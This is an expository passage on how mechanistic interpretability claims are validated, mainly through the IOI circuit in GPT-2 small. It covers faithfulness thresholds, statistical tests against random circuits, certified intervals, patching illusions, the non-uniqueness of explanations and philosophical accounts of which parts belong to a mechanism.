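The circuit's sufficiency score of 0.87 passes the mark of 0.70 but would fail at 0.90, the level that *Mechanistic Validity* considers strong. Using the 2.62 from Wang and colleagues' appendix would lower the score to 0.74, a much narrower pass. The score also varies with the ablation method, dropping below 0.50 under some methods, which fails the circuit, and exceeding 1.00 under others. A score above 1.00 passes because the mark has no upper limit, even though the circuit's output is then further from the full model's than it would be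 at 0.95. Finally, the score depends on how many prompts are averaged, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that about four were enough to reproduce the 0.87.

The minimality result favors the circuit because Wang and colleagues could remove other heads first to get the score of about 0.01 for the weakest head. The proposed test removes one head while every other member is intact, so heads with backups should score lower. The test also counts only decreases in faithfulness. If the researcher measures faithfulness by recovery, removing a negative name mover will probably raise faithfulness, and the head will fail as unnecessary despite its large effect. Using the absolute change would avoid this.

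The verdict on consistency depends on the claim. The list of 26 heads applies to one network, but the algorithm persisted across Pythia's checkpoints. The claim about the algorithm might therefore pass on two of the three kinds of replication if it were tested on a broader range of prompts.

### From marks to a verdict

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* uses the criteria to sort claims into five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. A claim needs evidence of necessity for the second tier, and of sufficiency, specificity, consistency and reliable measurement for the third. It must meet every condition of a tier, so strong results on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another. Two further verdicts, underdetermined and disconfirmed, are separate from the tiers.

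Unlike an average score, the tiers show a reader which evidence is missing. But they give four different answers when applied to IOI.

| Basis for the verdict | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Case study | The 26-head circuit | Causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported |
| Example for the third tier | The three name movers | Mechanistically supported |
| Convergence guide | The IOI circuit | Underdetermined |
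| The proposed marks and the measured 5% | The three name movers | Proposed |

The case study uses the word "approaching", which conflicts with the rule that a claim cannot be between tiers. The example for the third tier attributes 87% recovery to the three name movers, but that figure is for the whole circuit. The underdetermined verdict is based on an overlap of about 0 between a circuit found from the model's weights and one found by attribution patching. However, *Construct Validity* estimates an overlap of 0.67 between weight analysis and activation patching for IOI, and the case study estimates 0.61.

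The second-tier example has a problem with its control. It reports that ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 0.73, compared with 0.12 for random sets. If these figures are shares of the original performance, the random sets exceed the guide's limit of 0.05. If they are logits, the 0.73 doesn't match the absolute effect of 2.1 logits given in the same example.

Despite these errors, the list of criteria is still a good reminder of what to measure. But "passes the Mechanistic Validity thresholds" is a well-defined claim only if the researcher gives each pass mark, formula and ablation method.

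### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Researchers can replace a fixed pass mark with a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether a candidate circuit is more faithful than random circuits from a chosen reference distribution. The researchers build each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit has the required number of connections. They then count how often the candidate is more faithful than the random circuits.

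The parameter q* is the share of random circuits that the candidate has to beat. A binomial test checks whether the candidate wins often enough to reject the null hypothesis that its true chance of beating a random circuit is below q*. The researchers used 100 random circuits, q* = 0.9 and a significance level of 5%.

| q* | Wins needed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 |
| 0.8 | 87 |
| 0.9 | 96 |
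| 0.99 | Cannot pass |

A candidate that wins 93 of 100 comparisons passes at 0.8 and fails at 0.9. At 0.99, even 100 wins are not enough, because a circuit with a true success rate of exactly 99% would win all 100 comparisons 37% of the time. A pass at 0.99 would require at least 299 random circuits.

The size of the random circuits is just as important. A random circuit with most of the model's connections may contain the whole candidate, and should then be about as faithful. If 30% of the random circuits contain it, the researchers suggest setting q* to 0.7, as an upper limit on how strict the test can be. In this test, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

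The IOI circuit failed all three of the researchers' stricter tests, which compare circuits with an ideal. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. Under the tolerance the researchers chose, the circuit should outperform the model on 40% to 60% of prompts, but the IOI circuit did so on 24%. The independence test checks whether the complement's scores still carry information about the full model's scores, and for the IOI circuit they did (p = 0.01).

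For the minimality test, the researchers estimate how much an unnecessary connection matters by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new connections. Removing a real member of the circuit should have a larger effect than at least a share q* of these random removals, so raising q* makes the test stricter. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness, as could about 50% of those in the circuit that compares years. The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit, which passes the test in the main text but not in the appendix.

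Failing to reject a hypothesis is weak evidence for it. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data show no significant departure from the ideal, so a bad circuit can pass if it is tested on too few prompts. The researchers did not study how often this happens.

The choice of reference distribution changed one of the four necessity verdicts. Ablating each circuit did more damage than ablating random circuits from its complement, but the docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits came from the whole model. The ablation method also mattered. Ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when activations were replaced with those from prompts with different names, but not with zero ablation.

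A researcher who uses these tests still chooses the performance measure, the ablation method, the reference distribution, the size of the random circuits, q* and the significance level. The paper warns that people could misuse this freedom by trying several versions of a test until a circuit passes.

### Certifying a score during an experiment

Even with a fixed pass mark, a researcher can get a misleading pass by checking the score repeatedly and stopping when it happens to pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for any score between 0 and 1 that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

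For a sample size n chosen in advance, the simplest 95% interval is the average score plus or minus

√[ln(2/0.05) / 2n]

With 738 prompts, this is ±0.05. If the researcher wants to check after every prompt, the 5% chance of error has to cover all the checks. Asiaee's basic method assigns the nth check an error probability of

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

These probabilities add up to 5% over an unlimited number of checks. Substituting δₙ for 0.05 in the first formula widens the interval after 738 prompts to ±0.11, and reaching ±0.05 takes about 4,200 prompts. A more elaborate method that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in Asiaee's experiments.

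To certify a recovery of at least 0.70, the researcher keeps testing prompts until the lower end of the interval reaches 0.70. With the basic method, this takes about 270 prompts if the average stays at 0.87, and about 6,800 if it stays at 0.74. The number of prompts needed thus depends mainly on how close the result is to the pass mark.

The researcher can also concentrate on prompts or interventions that seem likely to cause failures. Asiaee corrects for this by giving less weight to cases sampled more often, so the estimate still describes the original population of tests.

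But a certificate covers only the score the researcher chose. Asiaee's recovery score is a ratio calculated separately for each prompt, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. In the earlier example with four prompts, where the circuit's errors cancelled out and the averages matched, two prompts would score 1 and two would score 0. The average recovery of 0.5 would reveal the failures, but the two overshoots would still count as perfect.

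The population of interventions is also part of the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples, the researcher swaps each variable in an explanation with probability p. Setting p to 0.5 causes much larger disruptions than setting it to 0.1, so the two settings test different claims. Under this method, the researcher chooses p, the prompts, the score and the level to certify.

### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

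A search algorithm can produce circuits of many sizes, and its faithfulness at one size may be unrepresentative. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections. With f for normalised faithfulness and k for the share of connections in circuit Cₖ, they define

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

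CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards components that improve performance. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and its best value is 0. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.2, the overshoot improves the method's CPR and worsens its CMD. A method that leaves out the negative name movers could therefore do well on CPR and badly on CMD.

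Integrating over circuit size avoids having to choose a single size, but it gives small circuits little weight. Circuits with more than half of the model's connections make up half of the range of k, while those with at most 1% make up about a hundredth of it. A method that excels at finding tiny circuits therefore gains little in its score. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to understand should look at the whole curve.

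Neither score has a pass mark. Mueller and colleagues note that their treatment of minimality is mainly useful for relative comparisons. The scores can show that one algorithm does better than another on IOI, but not that its circuit is good enough. Researchers still have to choose the metric and the counterfactual prompts, and Mueller and colleagues stress that both help define the task. To compare circuits against a correct answer, they also trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit and measured how well each method identified its connections.

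### Calibrating a metric on known systems

If the right explanation of a system is known, a researcher can check whether a metric accepts it and rejects wrong ones. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this with ten simulated systems in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built an explanation of each system by hand, then altered the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. They tested more than thirty metrics on the matching and mismatched pairs.

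Only causal metrics separated the pairs reliably, and only if they also tested the variables that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a system outputs A + B, but B is 0 on ordinary inputs, and the explanation is that the output equals A. This explanation correctly predicts the result of every intervention on A while B stays at 0. Setting B to 1 changes the output, which shows that it also depends on B. The corresponding test for a circuit is to intervene on its complement.

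Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error, a metric that includes such tests. It compares the explanation's output with the system's under matching interventions. It passed every discrimination test and could converge after as few as 30 sampled interventions.

This kind of calibration could provide a pass mark. If valid explanations had errors below 0.02 and invalid ones had errors above 0.15, any mark between those values would separate them. But a mark that works for ten simulated systems may not suit a language model, where explanations can be wrong in subtler ways. The result is better evidence about which metrics to avoid than about where to set the mark for GPT-2 small.

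The researcher also has to choose how to match parts of the explanation to parts of the system, how to measure differences in output, and whether to average the errors or report the worst one. The choice of interventions matters too. If B is never 1 in ordinary use, the failure of "the output equals A" may be irrelevant to a claim about ordinary inputs.

### Specifying a disconfirming result in advance

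All these methods leave choices that a researcher could make after seeing the results. To prevent this, Mechanistic Validity recommends that researchers specify what result would disconfirm their claim before they collect the evidence. They should name a metric, a threshold and a dataset, as in "faithfulness below 0.50 on paraphrased prompts under resampling". "The circuit doesn't work" is too vague. According to Mechanistic Validity, no known published circuit paper has stated such a quantitative condition in advance.

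Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* goes further by requiring researchers to register a prediction before generating the test data, then test it on models they have not yet examined. Generating the data afterwards prevents them from choosing a prediction they already know holds.

A good prediction follows from the proposed mechanism and could easily have been wrong. If GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not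 cause the errors. Wang and colleagues did not publish a threshold for this experiment beforehand, but they could have.

Setting separate marks for success and failure helps because a single mark forces a verdict on results that are too close to call. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the 26 heads are sufficient on new sentence templates. The researcher could plan to resample the complement, use 1,000 new prompts and give each prompt a recovery score between 0 and 1. The claim passes if the whole 95% interval is above 0.70, fails if the whole interval is below 0.50, and otherwise remains unresolved. With 1,000 prompts the simple interval is ±0.043, so an average above 0.743 is a pass and an average below 0.457 is a failure. An average of 0.72 would leave the claim unresolved, and the researcher would report it with its interval so that readers could apply their own marks.

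## Moving from a causal component to a mechanism

Suppose a group of attention heads has passed all three tests. Its effect survives a change of ablation method, its description has the right amount of detail, and the result holds on new prompts and in retrained models. The researcher can say that the heads make a difference to the answer, but still has to find out what they compute, how they depend on one another, and whether a rival account fits the same results.

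*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Organisation is how different components' roles depend on each other.

Their example of relevance without a clear role comes from zebra finches. Briefly silencing a brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, while permanently destroying the region makes the song deteriorate for a while before it recovers. Hu and colleagues conclude that sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect does not isolate what the region itself does. Ablating a component in a trained network resembles sudden silencing because the weights have no chance to adjust. Part of the damage may come from giving later components misleading input, which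 Li and Janson call spoofing.

To identify a component's role, the researcher has to state what the component supposedly does and work out what else should change when it is ablated. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit supposedly steer the name movers away from "John", so ablating them should make the name movers attend more to "John", and this shift in attention should cause most of the fall in the logit difference. If the logit difference fell but the attention did not change, the heads would have some other role.

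Finding out how components are organised requires intervening on them in combination. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts it. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Hu and colleagues take this to show that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown.

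### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

A component can appear to have a role it does not have. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested the small language model Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capitals with two cities as possible answers, and selected 12 neurons by their effect under zero ablation. Zeroing them lowered the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 selected neurons also lowered the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

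These neurons supply a roughly constant signal that the answer depends on, and there is no evidence that they carry anything about Paris in particular. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, and when Yavuz replaced them with those from questions about other capitals, the lead changed by 1% at most. Comparing ablation methods helps researchers avoid the natural but mistaken conclusion that these neurons help the model to recall capitals.

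A harder case to detect arises when researchers patch only part of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study patches along a single direction v, a vector of length 1. With p_A and p_B for the projections onto v of the activations on prompts A and B, the patched activation on prompt B is

patched = act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Suppose a component has two neurons. The first is 2 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, although later components would respond if it rose. The activations are (2, 0) on A and (0, 0) on B. If v points equally along both neurons, p_A is √2 and p_B is 0, and patching p_A into the run on B gives (1, 1). The second neuron has gone from 0 to 1, so the output may change just as it would if the model had used A's value.

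The direction combines a disconnected neuron, which differs between the prompts, with a dormant one, which can affect the output, so it only seems to store the difference between the prompts in a form the model uses. Replacing the whole activation gives (2, 0) and changes nothing downstream.

MLP blocks are especially prone to this illusion. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and maps their activations to a 768-entry output, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names in IOI sentences, although the layer contributes very little to the task.

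The same effect may explain an earlier finding that a small change to a layer's weights could make a model state a different fact even if the layer did not appear to store the original one. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway.

One could reply that both directions are real. In the example, the activation (2, 0) is also the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose effects on the second neuron cancel. On this view, the patch only separates two signals that the network already has. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of signals that cancel in this way.

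The same team did find a genuine direction in the residual stream, which carries name position, and confirmed its role with experiments on the intermediate steps as well as the output. A simple check for an MLP block is to remove the part of v that doesn't affect the block's output, then patch again. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 on both prompts, so the effect disappears.

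### How many mechanisms fit the same behaviour

Even when each intervention is sound, several mechanisms may fit the results. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

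They tried two strategies. The first finds a circuit and then interprets its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in all. The second starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

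Two interpretations can fit an even smaller network. Let h1 be the sum of the two inputs, h2 be ReLU(sum − 0.5), and the output be 3h1 − 4h2.

| Inputs equal to 1 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

On one reading, h1 detects whether at least one input is on, and h2 detects whether both are. For this reading, h1 counts as "on" at 1 or above, and h2 only at 1.5. The other reading reverses the roles, with h1 "on" only at 2 and h2 at 0.5 or above. Both readings give the right answer for every input.

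An intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose one input is on and we replace h1 with 0, its value when neither input is on. On the first reading, the network no longer detects any input, so the output should be 0. On the second, h1 was already "off", so the output should stay at 1. The network outputs −2, which counts as 0 if only values above 0.5 count as 1. The first reading also correctly predicts the result of every other such swap.

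In the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, however, rival explanations could all score perfectly on swaps. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

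The circuit counts probably overstate the disagreement. A circuit qualified if it reproduced the output, even if the full network didn't need it, and two circuits could differ by only one idle connection. The swap results are harder to dismiss. These results come from toy networks, but the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

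Yavuz looked for alternatives in real language models. The interpretability company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models, selected 12 neurons for each, and tested all 4,096 subsets. The activations came from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Simba".

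Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. Usually a few of the 12 were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each reverse the preference.

Two separate subsets of neurons may be parts of one mechanism, each large enough to reverse the correct answer's lead. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead is 2, any five neurons reverse it, and the 12 contain two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine overlap. The data fit this pattern, since separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 and in only 4 of the other 13. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results.) Even if there is one mechanism, the number in a claim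 that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer would be arbitrary.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that researchers don't need a single explanation. If they want an explanation only to predict and control a model, several may do equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Defenders of distributed alignment search have replied similarly to the subspace illusion, arguing that a direction that controls the output is useful however it works.

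*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study the same animal as an organism, a set of organs or a collection of cells, and the best description depends on the purpose. Similarly, when sparse autoencoders of different sizes split a model's activations into coarser or finer features, the difference doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong.

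But this argument covers only descriptions that differ in level or purpose. Méloux and colleagues kept both fixed and still found explanations that contradict each other, such as two different algorithms for the same output.

An explanation also has to be useful beyond the cases already tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, argue that success on a test task justifies relying on an explanation elsewhere only if the evidence rules out rivals that would pass the same test but fail in use. They call a set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish an equivalence class. On their view, an explanation doesn't have to be the only one in its class, but all the members must agree about whatever the researcher wants to use it for.

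Evidence is mixed on whether the circuits in such a class are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found them interchangeable for copying rare and common words, and obtained much the same result for subject-verb agreement in all five Pythia models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that circuits produced by varying seven choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher with two circuits for one task should therefore test each on the other's prompts before treating them as equivalent.

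Further constraints can shrink the class of candidate explanations. Preferring the sparsest circuit, the obvious constraint, did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They see more promise in the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out.

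### Deciding which parts belong to the mechanism

Philosophers of science have a related problem, which is how to tell which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. Only some of a worm's parts, for example, belong to the mechanism by which it backs away from a touch on the head. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part belongs to the mechanism if some intervention on the part changes what the whole does, and some intervention on what the whole does changes the part.

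Each direction rules out a different mistake. Blood flow in the brain rises while a person performs a mental task, but preventing the rise does not stop the person from performing the task, so Craver excludes blood flow from the mechanism. An attention head would be excluded for the same reason if its activation followed the indirect object but ablating it changed nothing, unless another component compensated for the ablation.

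Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the second kind of intervention is impossible. Kistler (2025) explains in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* that the worm's movement consists of what its neurons and muscles do. Anything that changes the movement must therefore also change some of them, and not by way of the movement. This breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention must reach its effect only through the variable it targets. Networks have the same problem, because no one can change "identifying the indirect object" first and leave every head and MLP block to respond afterwards.

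Woodward had already relaxed the rule in 2015 to allow an intervention on a whole to change its parts too. Kistler notes that this is controversial, because it may attribute effects of the parts to the whole.

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, avoid intervening on the whole. They treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, and count a part as belonging to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. Their "matched interlevel experiments" would require four things of a study of name mover 9.9:

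1. Ablate the head on an IOI prompt and observe a change in the answer.
2. Insert the head's activation for "Mary" into a run that would not otherwise produce "Mary", and observe that "Mary" becomes more likely.
3. Run IOI prompts normally and observe that the head becomes active in the way the hypothesis says.
4. Check that the activity in all three experiments is of the same kind and in overlapping ranges.

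Most ablation studies do only the first. The matching condition is the philosophers' version of the worry about off-distribution activations. Overstimulating one of the worm's touch neurons can kill the neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair never does, so the neuron's death is not evidence of how the worm responds to touch.

Craver and colleagues present these experiments as sufficient evidence, but don't require every part to pass them. A person can lose one kidney without much change in the blood because the other takes over, and a name mover with backups can fail the first experiment for the same reason. The experiments also miss parts that have to stay the same. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle is essential, but pedalling doesn't change it and nobody can propel the bicycle by adjusting it. The 12 neurons with the nearly constant signal in Yavuz's first experiment seem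 to be parts of this kind.

### Passing every test without lying on the route

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the matched experiments are not even sufficient to show that a component belongs to a mechanism, if belonging means carrying influence from input to output. Their counterexample has a component, a second route that always passes on the input, and three background conditions, which in a network could be three kinds of prompt.

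| Kind of prompt | When the component is on | What the output needs | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | The component and the second route | Ablating the component |
| 2 | Never, unless someone switches it on | The component only | Activating the component |
| 3 | When the input is on | The second route only | Recording the component |

A researcher who happened to run each experiment on the right kind of prompt would get three positive results, with matching activations. But the input does not affect the output through the component on any kind of prompt, because the input does not affect the component on the first two kinds, and the component does not affect the output on the third.

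The remedy is to run all the experiments on the same prompts and then test the route directly. The researcher changes the input, holds the second route at its original value, and checks whether the output still changes. In a transformer, this means freezing the other components, as in the compensation experiments.

Baumgartner and Casini also object that the matched experiments cannot exclude anything, since a part that fails them may still belong. Their own account, called no de-coupling, starts from the impossibility that defeated Craver's original test. If a whole cannot change without some of its parts changing, that is what marks them as its parts. A set of parts makes up the mechanism if

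- each member is a part of the phenomenon in space and time;
- everything that causes a change in the phenomenon also causes a change in at least one member;
- no member is superfluous for this coupling;
- the coupling survives however many further causes researchers discover.

An ablation study can test whether a circuit is the whole mechanism for a behaviour by holding every member of the circuit at its normal activation, changing the rest of the network, and checking whether the behaviour changes. For example, GPT-2 small's last MLP block runs after every attention head, so ablating it cannot alter any head's activation. If ablating it changes the logit difference, the 26 heads in the circuit are not the whole mechanism for indirect object identification (IOI).

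One such result refutes a proposed set, but repeatedly failing to find one does not prove the set complete. Baumgartner and Casini accept that support for a set is always inductive. Their account leaves out the bicycle bracket but includes both kidneys, possibly in different minimal sets, which suggests that it could include backup heads.

Kistler thinks that experiments of either kind directly reveal only causal relations, which researchers then combine with knowledge of where the parts are and when they act. That knowledge is hard to get for a worm but exact for a transformer, because the architecture fixes which components contain which others and the order in which they run. Interpretability researchers can therefore set aside much of the metaphysical dispute, but they still need the experiments, especially the activation and route tests that single ablations omit.

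### Stating the assumptions

Whichever account a researcher prefers, inferring a mechanism from an experiment requires assumptions that the experiment doesn't test. Lin and Liu (2026) call these identification assumptions in *Position*, a paper on disclosure in interpretability research. They argue that researchers report validation scores, such as faithfulness, instead of stating these assumptions.

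For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the output metric captures the behaviour in question. The subspace illusion violates the second assumption, yet the patch still gets a good score.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, none of which had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation score as causal support, and three more partly did so. The other two distinguished validation scores from causal support, and both were about the failures of such scores.

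The sample is small and chosen by hand, and one person did the coding. A larger audit of 30 papers adds less than it appears to. It reports that none of the 30 has a dedicated section, but its two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, not the main texts. They counted either 19 or 26 papers that substitute a score for an assumption, depending on how their disagreements were settled.

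The charge is also somewhat unfair to the IOI paper, which Lin and Liu code as having no test that could have counted against its claims. Wang and colleagues did test whether their circuit was complete, and published the subsets of heads for which it failed the test. But they did not make the kind of statement Lin and Liu want about what that failure implies for the claim that the 26 heads are the circuit.

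As a remedy, Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or a possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. They concede that such sections could turn into boilerplate.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

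Joshi and colleagues address the same gap by examining how claims are worded. They use the three rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Associational evidence shows that an activation is correlated with a behaviour. Interventional evidence shows that changing the activation changes the behaviour on average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on one prompt if the activation had been different.

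Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method reached. For example, researchers would ablate some components and then write that these "encode" a concept or are "the circuit". The count depends on how one reads such wording. Joshi and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study and treat the mismatch as a sign of unsettled vocabulary, not of unreliable results.

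Their remedy is to name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. An ablation can measure, for example, the average fall in logit difference when these heads are mean-ablated on IOI prompts. Calling these heads "the mechanism for IOI" also implies that they are necessary and that no other set would do. A patching result that shows one sufficient way to change the output establishes neither claim.

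Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung and describe evidence at that level as exceptionally hard to obtain. It seems easier to obtain for a single prompt in a neural network. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and keep everything else the same, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The researcher does have to specify which later components may respond and which stay frozen, because a name mover can be necessary when later components are frozen but dispensable when they can respond. Uniqueness is harder to establish, since rerunning one circuit cannot rule out another that nobody has tried.
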